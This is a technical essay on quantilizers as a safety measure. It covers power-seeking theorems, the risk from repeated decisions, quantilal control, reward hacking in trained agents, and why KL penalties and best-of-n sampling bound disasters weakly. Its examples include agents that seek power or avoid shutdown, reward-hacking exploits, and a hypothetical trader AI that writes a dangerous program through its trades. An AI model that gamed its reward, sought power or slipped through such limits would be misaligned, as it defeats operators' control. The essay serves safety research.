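The quantilizer also favours fruit in four orders out of six. It is less decisive than the maximiser, but it has the same tendency to stay alive.

In the general theorem, the agent's options include a small set A and a larger set B that contains n copies of A. A copy is a group of options in B that would become A if some outcomes swapped labels, without changing the full set of options or the other copies. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death, and each fruit is a copy of it. For any utility function, among all the ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes, those that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one. If B contains the outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying active and gaining resources, n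 could be very large.

This holds for every q, for satisficers, and even for agents that *minimise* utility. All these rules depend only on the expected utility of each option. If two outcomes swap utilities, the agent's chances of choosing them swap too, so the rule itself doesn't favour the smaller set.

It would be strange, however, to trust a uniform distribution over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that heads for random destinations has to be competent enough to reach them, and it has to stay active on the way. Taylor instead proposed drawing from actions that people might take, most of which don't involve gaining unusual power.

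The proof for quantilizers doesn't work when the base distribution is non-uniform. Swapping two outcomes' utilities doesn't swap their base probabilities, so the agent may still prefer the same outcome as before. Suppose death has a base probability of 90 per cent and each fruit has 5 per cent. The table counts how many of the six possible utility rankings make each choice more likely.

| q | Orders favouring death | Orders favouring fruit |
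|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 4 |

With a biased base distribution, unlike a uniform one, the result depends on q. At q = 0.5, the bias determines the result whatever the utilities are, but at q = 0.05 it no longer affects the count, and the quantilizer has the same tendency as a maximiser.

The 1/q bound shows roughly where the change can happen. Let p be the total base probability of all power-seeking plans. The quantilizer chooses one of them with probability at most p/q, which is less than half when q is greater than 2p. If one in a million human plans is power-seeking, the agent will usually choose a different kind of plan at any q above one in 500,000, whatever its utility function is. Avoiding power-seeking plans most of the time is a low standard for safety, since even at q = 0.001 the agent could still choose one 1 time in 1,000. If operators run the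 agent again whenever it does nothing useful, the risk depends on the ratio ε/s instead.

The theorem may also reveal little about any particular agent. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the earlier theorem about maximisers and expects many of his points to apply to its extensions. One is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can infer little about what it will do from what it would do under most rearrangements of those values. To predict its behaviour, we would need some reason to think it could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

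Thorstad also imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. According to Thorstad, if agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy fix for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

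This objection applies directly to a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, because designers could make it safer just by dividing each harmless outcome into a thousand slightly different ones. The theorem does show that replacing a maximiser with a quantilizer doesn't by itself remove the incentive to gain power. But it doesn't give the probability that a quantilizer will gain power, which depends on the proxy and the base distribution its operators choose. If the proxy is profit, a simpler reason to worry is that control over a market is profitable.

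### Jermyn's argument that power and danger rise together

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that quantilizing a model increases its danger as much as it increases its power. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. A quantilizer makes such rare outcomes more likely, whether they are good or bad. As q falls, its outputs are also more likely to come from the model imitating a very capable author or a deceptive AI.

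Jermyn adds that the gain in power is small for the computing it requires. The straightforward way to build a quantilizer from a language model is to draw about 1/q outputs and keep the best, which gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so each extra bit doubles the computing. Jermyn thinks developers would probably achieve more by using the same resources for a larger model or longer training.

The gain from each bit depends on how the scores are distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's outputs, considers outputs whose true quality is normally distributed. The average gain from choosing one of N outputs is then at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, whatever the selection method. The table applies this limit with N = 1/q.

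| q | Bits of selection | Outputs drawn, and largest increase in any risk | Largest average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| One in a million | 20 | 1 million | 5.3 |
| One in a billion | 30 | 1 billion | 6.4 |

Going from 10 bits to 30 multiplies both the computation needed and the limit on risk by a million, but less than doubles the limit on the gain. This supports Jermyn's doubts about very small q. With an exponential tail, each bit would add the same amount to the average score, but would still double the computation needed.

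Some of this sampling might be avoidable. A commenter suggested training a second model on the quantilizer's outputs, so that it could produce similar ones in a single draw. The second model's errors would come after the filtering, so they would add to the risk directly instead of being multiplied by 1/q. But each filtered training example would still take about 1/q draws to produce. In small environments whose rules are fully known, an algorithm can also find a quantilizing policy without drawing and discarding huge numbers of actions, but no comparable shortcut seems to exist for open-ended tasks.

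Jermyn also mentions a variant in Taylor's paper called "targeted impact", which is supposed to avoid the trade-off between power and safety. Jermyn couldn't follow the argument for it, because it seemed to lead to the same algorithm, and asked readers for an explanation. Nobody gave one in the replies under the essay.

### Which comparison is fair?

The main reply to Jermyn was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't draw from a generative model, such as an agent trained purely to maximise a reward. They were never meant to make generative models themselves safer. The title of Taylor's paper, which MIRI announced as *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*, supports this reading. It also mentions only *limited* optimisation, which fits the commenter's condition that the task shouldn't need much filtering.

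An example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose again that s is one in 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, and that extreme strategies score highest, followed by useful ones.

| Agent | Chance of success | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 1 in a million |
| Quantilizer, q = one in a million | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
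| Quantilizer, q = one in a billion | 0 | Certain |
| Maximiser | 0 | Certain |

Compared with the unfiltered model, the first quantilizer is about 1,000 times as likely to succeed and 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster. Jermyn is right to call the trade-off "equal" in these terms. But the operators may be glad to accept it, because the agent goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, while the chance of disaster is still only one in a million. Compared with the maximiser, the same quantilizer is a million times less likely to cause a disaster.

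The next 10 bits make the agent worse under either comparison, because it was already succeeding almost every time and disaster becomes 1,000 times more likely. By 30 bits, the quantilizer causes a disaster as reliably as the maximiser does, and the reply to Jermyn no longer holds.

For moderate q, a quantilizer should be compared with what the operators would use otherwise. If they would train a maximiser, the quantilizer is a clear improvement as long as its base distribution is safe. If they would use the unfiltered model and accept that it often fails, the quantilizer adds risk, and they have to decide whether the extra successes are worth it. Jermyn's preferred alternative, a larger model, is harder to compare. It might raise s without any filtering, but it has its own base distribution, and no bound like 1/q limits how much more common extreme strategies are in it than in the smaller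 model.

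## What happens when a quantilizer makes many decisions

The 1/q bound applies to a single draw from the base distribution, but a trading agent that runs for a year makes thousands of draws. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

How much the risk grows over many decisions depends on the type of harm. Some harms add up because each decision carries its own risk, as when any single trade could crash the market. Over N decisions, the total risk from these harms is at most N times the risk from one decision. Other harms come from a pattern of decisions that are harmless alone but disastrous together. Such a pattern can become (1/q)^N times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

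### Harms that add up

The chance that at least one of N decisions causes a disaster is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each of these is at most ε/q, so the total is at most Nε/q. This holds even if the decisions influence one another, as long as ε is correct for every situation the agent gets into. Similarly, the total expected hidden cost is at most Nk/q, which is 1/q times the expected hidden cost of N draws from the base distribution.

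Suppose ε is one in a million, q is 0.01, and the extreme strategies always rank highest. If the draws are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Decisions | Bound Nε/q | Chance of disaster for the quantilizer | Chance of disaster for imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% |

Until disaster becomes likely, the quantilizer stays about 100 times as risky as the people it imitates. Repetition therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee relative to people, but operators usually care about the total risk. To keep that below some limit Δ, q must be at least Nε/Δ. With 10,000 decisions and a limit of 1 per cent, q has to be 1 in this example, which rules out any selection.

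Repetition also makes it harder to find a q that is both safe and useful. If useful actions have a base probability of one in 1,000 at each decision and Δ is 1 per cent, a single decision is safe enough as long as ε is below about one in 100,000. For 10,000 decisions, ε must be below about one in a billion.

The condition that ε is correct in every situation is hard to meet, because the agent's earlier choices help determine which situations it faces. After several unusual trades, it may hold positions that few human traders have ever held. A learned model is least reliable in such situations, and people themselves might act more recklessly than usual.

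### Two games, played separately or together

In a 2015 forum post, Taylor used two simple games to illustrate harmful patterns. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that many points. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5 per cent.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws each number from the range 0.875 to 1. An agent that quantilizes the games together ranks pairs of numbers by their total and draws from the best eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

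| | Base distribution | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total score | 1 | 1.875 | 1.667 |
| Chance that both numbers are at least 0.875 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Largest possible amplification of a pair | 1 | 64 | 8 |

Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. Quantilizing each number separately makes the expected cost 64 times that of the base distribution, while quantilizing the pair makes it 8 times that of the base distribution.

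If each number instead has its own hidden cost and the two costs add up, the separate method also stays within the eightfold limit. For example, suppose every number above 0.875 has a cost of one point. Over the two games, the base distribution then has an average cost of a quarter of a point, and the separate quantilizer has a cost of two points, which is eight times as much.

An operator could keep the games separate and still limit every pair to a factor of 8 by raising q in each game to √(1/8), or about 0.354. The average total would then be 1.646, slightly less than the joint method's 1.667. The joint method does better because it allows a mediocre number in one game when the number in the other is high enough.

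### A harmful program written in trades

In Taylor's other example, an AI trades Google shares. Every minute it either buys or sells one share, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50 per cent. A second computer records every trade in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. After a million trades, the second computer runs the file as a program.

Suppose the AI times its sales so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI. Random trading would produce a given n-bit program with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits. Yet none of the AI's trades is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so an operator who assumed that the total hidden harm is the sum of the hidden harm from each trade would wrongly conclude that this trader is at most twice as harmful as random trading.

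The trader in this story is not a quantilizer, and Taylor notes that quantilizing each minute independently wouldn't lead to this outcome. If a quantilizer ranks buying and selling by expected profit, its trades follow the market, so it would write the harmful program only by an extraordinary coincidence. The example is an objection to the assumption that costs are additive, because under that assumption operators would have no reason to reject the malicious trader.

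The file that runs itself is far-fetched, but many ordinary harms also result from steps that are harmless on their own. Instructions for making a poison consist of common words, none of which is dangerous by itself. A trader might corner the market in a company's shares by buying a large block every day for a month, though a single purchase of that size may do no harm.

### When separate decisions are dangerous

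Taylor's intuition was that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous. She asked whether some assumption about costs could permit it while still forbidding the trader that writes a harmful program. Such an assumption would have to fall in strictness between additive costs and allowing harm to depend on any pattern.

The intuition is reasonable when the agent ranks each action by its immediate results, because a harmful pattern becomes much more likely only if its steps all happen to score well for separate reasons. The intuition is less convincing when the agent ranks actions by their eventual results, because one high-scoring but disastrous plan can raise the score of every step towards it.

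Suppose an extreme plan has ten steps, and at each step, one in ten people who had completed the earlier steps would take it. The table covers the case where each step ranks highest when the agent reaches it, and the whole plan ranks highest among whole plans.

| Method | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 in 10 billion |
| Quantilize the whole plan at q = 0.1 | 1 in a billion |
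| Quantilize each step at q = 0.5 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilize each step at q = 0.1 | Certain |

A small q per step can make long plans attractive as well as likely if the agent predicts its own later choices. At q = 0.1, it can count on finishing the plan, so the first step looks as profitable as the whole plan. At q = 0.5, it would probably abandon the plan partway, which may lower the value of starting.

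### The price of quantilizing the whole policy

Operators can avoid the problem by quantilizing only once, over whole policies. A policy is a rule for how to act in every situation. Operators draw one policy from the top fraction q of a distribution over policies, and the agent follows it to the end. The 1/q bound then covers everything the agent does, including any pattern its decisions form.

But this single factor has to cover the whole run. Suppose the operators allow an overall factor of 1,000 across 100 independent steps. If they divide it equally, each step can have a factor of 1,000^(1/100), or about 1.07, so the per-step q is about 0.93. The agent then discards only the worst 7 per cent of actions at each step, which is barely different from imitation.

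Dividing the factor equally among the steps isn't the best way to use it. The next table assumes that, under the base distribution, the steps' scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It compares drawing each step separately at the permitted per-step q with drawing once from the best 0.1 per cent of complete runs, ranked by total score.

| Steps | Per-step q | Average total: imitation | Separate draws | One draw for the whole run |
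|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 50 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 5,000 | 5,003 | 5,097 |

If the quantilizer makes a separate draw for each decision, its total gain over imitation never exceeds about 3.5 points, however long the run is. If it makes one draw for the whole run, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of decisions. That is much better, but the gain per decision still shrinks, from 0.5 points for a single decision to about 0.01 points in a run of 10,000.

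These figures assume that success at each step is independent of success at the others, as if a different person made each decision. But real people differ in lasting ways. If the base distribution picks one person and copies that person's behaviour throughout, a q of 0.001 can select someone who does well at all 100 steps. Quantilizing the whole policy is therefore more useful than the per-step figure of 0.93 suggests, if the base distribution preserves these differences.

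The same consistency makes harmful plans more common. In the ten-step example, a person who has decided to corner a market doesn't have a 90 per cent chance of stopping at each step. If one trader in 100,000 is that determined, the plan has a base probability of about one in 100,000 rather than one in 10 billion. Operators who estimated ε by multiplying the probabilities that an average person would take each step would get far too low a figure.

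In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the agent that chooses among policies with separate sets of rewarding states also picks a policy only once. It picks at random, favoring policies whose reward comes from more states. If a policy visits only one state, that state may be corrupt, but if a policy collects reward in many states, it is very unlikely that all of them are corrupt. This weighting helps only if corrupt states are scattered. If one fault corrupts a whole region, a policy can collect false reward from many states at once.

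### Quantilal control

A less restrictive method would limit harm over the whole run without treating every possible pattern as dangerous. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy showed how to find the best policy of this kind exactly for finite Markov decision processes. Kosoy calls this approach quantilal control.

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A finite process has finitely many states and actions. In Kosoy's version, each state carries a reward, and later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

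The designers supply a reference policy, such as a description of how a person would act in each state, instead of a base distribution over single actions. They also assume that each state has a fixed, hidden, nonnegative penalty. The penalty for a run is the average over time, with later steps discounted as they are for rewards. The operators don't know the penalties, but they know that the average under the reference policy is at most k.

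Let v(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let v₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. As with a single decision, an adversary would put the whole penalty on the state whose share the policy has multiplied most. This gives

guaranteed value = average reward − k × the largest value of v(s)/v₀(s).

A quantilal policy is one with the highest guaranteed value, which is the policy's average score minus k times the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and how often the reference policy does. For a single decision, the largest ratio is 1/q, so the formula becomes Taylor's guarantee, the average score minus k/q. If a policy enters a state that the reference policy never visits, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

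In an invented example, a warehouse robot earns 0 points per step in zone A, 8 in zone B and 10 in zone C. The reference policy's average hidden penalty is at most 0.5, and the discount is small enough to ignore.

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.7 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Maximiser | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 20 | 0 |
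| Quantilal, free to move | 0 | 75% | 25% | 8.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Quantilal, must return to A after each visit | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.5 | 3 |

When the robot can move freely, the best policy is the same as an ordinary quantilizer applied to states, with q = 0.2. But if it has to return to A after every visit to B or C, it can't discard A however badly A scores, so the best policy is no longer just the top-scoring part of the reference distribution. Kosoy points out that this is generally true in a Markov decision process, because an agent often has to pass through some states to reach others.

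Kosoy proved several results about these policies.

- There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If the discount shrinks rewards by the same fraction at each step, the policy doesn't need to know the time either.
- A quantilal policy may have to choose at random. An ordinary reward-maximising agent in the same process never needs to.
- The guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount. If the reference policy doesn't change over time, the value also settles to a limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.
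- A computer can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The last result assumes the same constant discount. Kosoy first gave a method for approximating a quantilal policy as closely as desired, and then one for computing it exactly. The exact method turns the problem into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints.

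1. The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for every state and action, the share of time the agent spends in that state taking that action.
2. The shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and they have to fit the way the environment moves the agent from state to state.
3. The agent spends no time in states that the reference policy never visits.
4. For every other state s, V can be at most the average reward minus k × v(s)/v₀(s).
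5. The computer finds the shares that make V as large as possible. In each state, the agent then takes each action in proportion to its share.

The fourth step has one constraint for each state where the adversary could put the whole penalty. No mixture of these penalties is worse for the agent than the worst single one, so V is a guarantee.

By Kosoy's standard, quantilizing a whole run is not fundamentally harder than maximising reward over it. But the method requires a complete description of the environment and of how often the reference policy visits each state. Kosoy planned to extend it to environments the agent has to learn about, including ones with irreversible traps.

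### Which patterns the cost assumption leaves out

Kosoy's cost assumption is broader than assuming that each action has its own separate cost. In the ten-step example, suppose that completing the plan puts the market in a new state, "cornered". An agent that quantilizes each step at q = 0.5 can reach that state about 1,000 times as often as people do, even though it never makes any action more than twice as likely. Quantilal control penalizes such a policy for the full factor of 1,000.

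The harm must come from being in a state, though, and the total must be proportional to the time spent there. This excludes three types of pattern:

- harms that depend on the order of events, such as mixing two chemicals in the wrong sequence, if the state doesn't record what the agent has already added;
- harms that need a combination of visits, such as collecting one half of a password in each of two rooms;
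- harms that grow faster than the time spent, such as radiation that is harmless for an hour and deadly for a day.

The share trader is an example of the first case. If the state contains only the current price and the agent's holdings, it doesn't include the file on the other computer, so no set of penalties on states can represent the harm.

Designers can extend the guarantee to a pattern of actions by adding the relevant history to the state. For the chemicals, a record of one past action may be enough. But 100 buy-or-sell decisions have about 10³⁰ possible histories, and a state that records them all makes the linear program far too large to solve. So designers must choose what to record, which requires knowing roughly which patterns could be harmful. Quantilizers were supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

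This partly answers Taylor's request for an intermediate assumption. It allows many decisions without assuming that actions cause harm only individually, but whether it accounts for a given harmful pattern of actions depends on how the designers describe the state.

### Experiments with limits on visited states

Research on reward hacking, in which an agent raises its proxy reward while doing badly on the true goal, supports limiting states instead of actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied an agent that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Each of the trained agent's doses was only slightly lower than a trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

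Small changes had accumulated in the patient's body. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in actions can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward over the trusted policy. A penalty on differences in the states and actions visited can provide a guarantee, although the guaranteed improvement can't always be made greater than zero.

Their preferred penalty uses the average amplification over the agent's run, while Kosoy's uses the largest. It is based on a quantity called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which equals 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer that draws from exactly the top fraction q. The guarantee also depends on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted policy. Measured in standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

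(improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8, proxy rewards are uniform, and the agent can divide its time freely among states. At q = 0.5 the guaranteed improvement is about 0.33 standard deviations. At q = 0.1 the formula gives about −0.30, so the stronger selection might leave the operators worse off than the trusted policy. As with k, the operators' estimate of r could be misleading if a rare disaster is missing from their data.

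The researchers trained agents in four simulated tasks that each involve a series of decisions. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The gridworld is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
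| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on visited states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The penalty on visits did better in all four tasks, and in the glucose task it recovered most of the possible improvement, since an agent trained on the true reward scored −43.4. These results use the best penalty strength for each method. Operators who can't observe the true reward would have to guess that strength, but the researchers found that the penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes a good guess easier.

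A later test, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), was less encouraging. It compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe one, one that exploits the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both of the others.

A penalty on distance from the safe policy can fail to make a real improvement the best option, however strong or weak the penalty is. Suppose the safe policy scores 5 on the proxy, the improvement scores 10 and the exploit scores 20, and that the improvement is 4 units from the safe policy and the exploit is 5. The improvement beats the safe policy only if the penalty is below 1.25 points per unit of distance, but it beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 10. An agent trained under the penalty might still settle on a useful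 policy between these three, but the comparison didn't test that. Quantilal control can have the same problem, because it also discourages visits to unfamiliar states, whether they are harmful or merely new.

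## Tests of quantilization and its approximations in language models

Few researchers have tested quantilizers directly. Developers of language models often use a similar method called best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. Most of the evidence on what happens when a system optimizes strongly for a flawed score comes from studies of this method, but nearly all of them measure average quality rather than the chance of a disaster.

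### Carey's three games

Carey modified three standard test environments so that the score the agent received differed from its true performance. People supplied the demonstrations by playing each game.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True performance | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
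| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a hopping robot leans forward | How long it keeps going and how far it travels | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy those. A second agent learned to imitate all the demonstrations, and a third learned by trial and error to maximise the proxy.

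The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the maximisers but mostly not of the imitators.

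Quantilization did best in Hopper, which isn't what the theory predicts. Carey's theorems give a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games where hidden benefits have an upper limit. Carey gives two reasons why a guarantee might not carry over to a trained agent: the demonstrations are only a sample from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the slice it learns from. At q = 0.01, the slice contains only about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

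The Hopper agents also don't fit the definition of a quantilizer, because at each joint they make the average of the movements the network predicts instead of drawing one at random. An average of several human movements may be a movement no human made, so the 1/q bound doesn't cover these agents.

The paper is inconsistent about which values of q it tested. Its method description gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results graph shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Quantilization clearly beat imitation only at 0.01, which is outside the first range, so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on that result.

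None of the games contains a rare catastrophe; the worst outcome is a low score. Even 3,835 demonstrations would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including a strategy that one player in a million uses. The experiments show that quantilizers can avoid exploits that trap a maximiser, but they don't test how the risk from extreme strategies grows as q falls.

### Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit

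Best-of-n sampling can return an output only if that output is among the n draws. Each draw produces output a with probability γ(a), so the chance that a appears at least once is at most nγ(a). No output therefore becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model, so n corresponds to 1/q in the quantilizer's bound. The bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds for any rule for choosing among n draws.

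*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output a. Let F be the base probability of drawing an output that scores no higher than a, and F⁻ the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns a with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. If extreme strategies have total base probability ε and outscore everything else, best-of-n returns one of them with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to nε when nε is small.

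Applied to the ten trading plans, with tied plans grouped together, the formula gives these results.

| | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crash plan | 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Chance of a plan outside the top 10% | 90% | 0 | 35% |
| Average score | 21.9 | 59.0 | 53.1 |

Best-of-10 is almost as likely as the quantilizer to crash the market, but it scores less because all ten draws sometimes miss the top tenth. This fits Taylor's proof that no policy with the same limit on amplification can score higher than a quantilizer. The quantilizer also does better when scores vary continuously. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that a best-of-n output beats an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 91 per cent for n = 10. A quantilizer's output beats an ordinary one with probability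 1 − q/2, which is 95 per cent at q = 0.1.

Drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one of the best 100 at random comes closer to a true quantilizer. Picking at random from the top m of N draws makes any output at most N/m times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The limit here is therefore 10, the same as for best-of-10, but this method requires 100 times as many draws.

Some developers save computation by choosing the best of n samples for each block of text instead of for the whole answer. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and departure from the base model with an n about ten times smaller. But it brings back the problem of repeated decisions, because the possible increase in the frequency of harm multiplies with each block. If an answer has ten blocks, each the best of six, a harmful combination can appear up to 6¹⁰ (about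 60 million) times as often as in the base model's answers, compared with up to 60 times as often when the whole answer is the best of 60.

### Why a KL penalty gives weaker protection

Developers also train language models to increase a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. This divergence, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the new model than under the base model, averaged over outputs sampled from the new model.

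A quantilizer that takes exactly the top fraction q makes each remaining output 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/q). Beirami and colleagues show that ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula researchers had commonly used for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, is only an upper bound. If the base model produces two outputs with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

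A KL limit restricts an average, so an agent can make a rare action enormously more likely if it takes the action only some of the time. Suppose ε is one in a billion and the limit is 1 nat. Let the agent take extreme strategies with probability p and otherwise behave like the base model. Its KL divergence is

p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The highest p within the limit is about 0.059, as the following steps confirm.

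1. The extreme strategies become 0.059/ε, or 59 million, times as likely, and the logarithm of that is 17.89.
2. The first term is 0.059 × 17.89, or 1.056.
3. The second term is about 0.941 × ln(0.941), or −0.057.
4. The total is 0.999 nats, just inside the limit.

A KL limit of 1 nat permits about a 6 per cent chance of disaster. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = e⁻¹, or 0.37, and its chance of disaster is at most ε/0.37, or 2.7 in a billion. The table gives the same comparison for other limits.

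| KL limit (nats) | Highest chance of disaster under the limit | q with the same divergence | Highest chance for that quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.90 | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.37 | 2.7 in a billion |
| 5 | 27% | 0.0067 | 148 in a billion |
| 10 | 52% | 0.000045 | 22,000 in a billion |

The second column shows a worst case, and whether a trained agent reaches it depends on the scores. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each action's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If every ordinary action scores 0, every extreme one scores 1 and β is 1/18, extreme strategies become about 60 million times as likely, which is essentially the worst case.

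The result is very different if ordinary scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and extreme strategies score only just above 1. The best policy with a divergence of 1 nat then picks an extreme strategy about seven times in a billion, which isn't much worse than the quantilizer. But if the extreme strategies score 3 and β stays the same, the chance of picking one rises to nearly 2 per cent. A KL penalty therefore protects least against strategies that score far above everything else. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so raising the top scores doesn't change how often it picks those strategies.

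Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that amplification under a KL penalty can grow exponentially with the range of scores divided by β. They instead penalize χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used for visited states. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1/18, their method makes no action more than 19 times as likely as under the base model.

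### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward models whose scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that there are then policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the chance of scoring above x is 1/x². Scores above a million then have a base probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 10,000 gains at least 100 points on average, but its KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of scores above a billion can gain the same 100 points with a KL divergence of about 0.000002 nats.

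If the very high scores come from errors in the reward model, this policy is hardly more useful than the base model, because it behaves like the base model 9,999 times in 10,000. Kwa and his co-authors call this result catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means a complete failure to improve on the base model rather than a disaster. But if the overrated outputs were disastrous, the same small divergence would permit a disaster one time in 10,000.

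The result reverses when the score is the sum of true value and an independent error, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit. The best policy's true value then grows without limit as the designers weaken the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove two further theorems that apply to quantilizers, although their paper doesn't use the term. The theorems concern an agent that samples from the base distribution, conditional on the score exceeding a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the errors in the score have a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the agent's average true value keeps growing as q approaches zero. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average returns to that of the base distribution. Very strong selection can therefore fail to raise true value even when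 there are no extreme strategies.

The independence assumption leaves out the main danger for a quantilizer, that an action may score well *because* it does something harmful. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They examined Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A computer search for high-scoring sequences found none that would help an agent much. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

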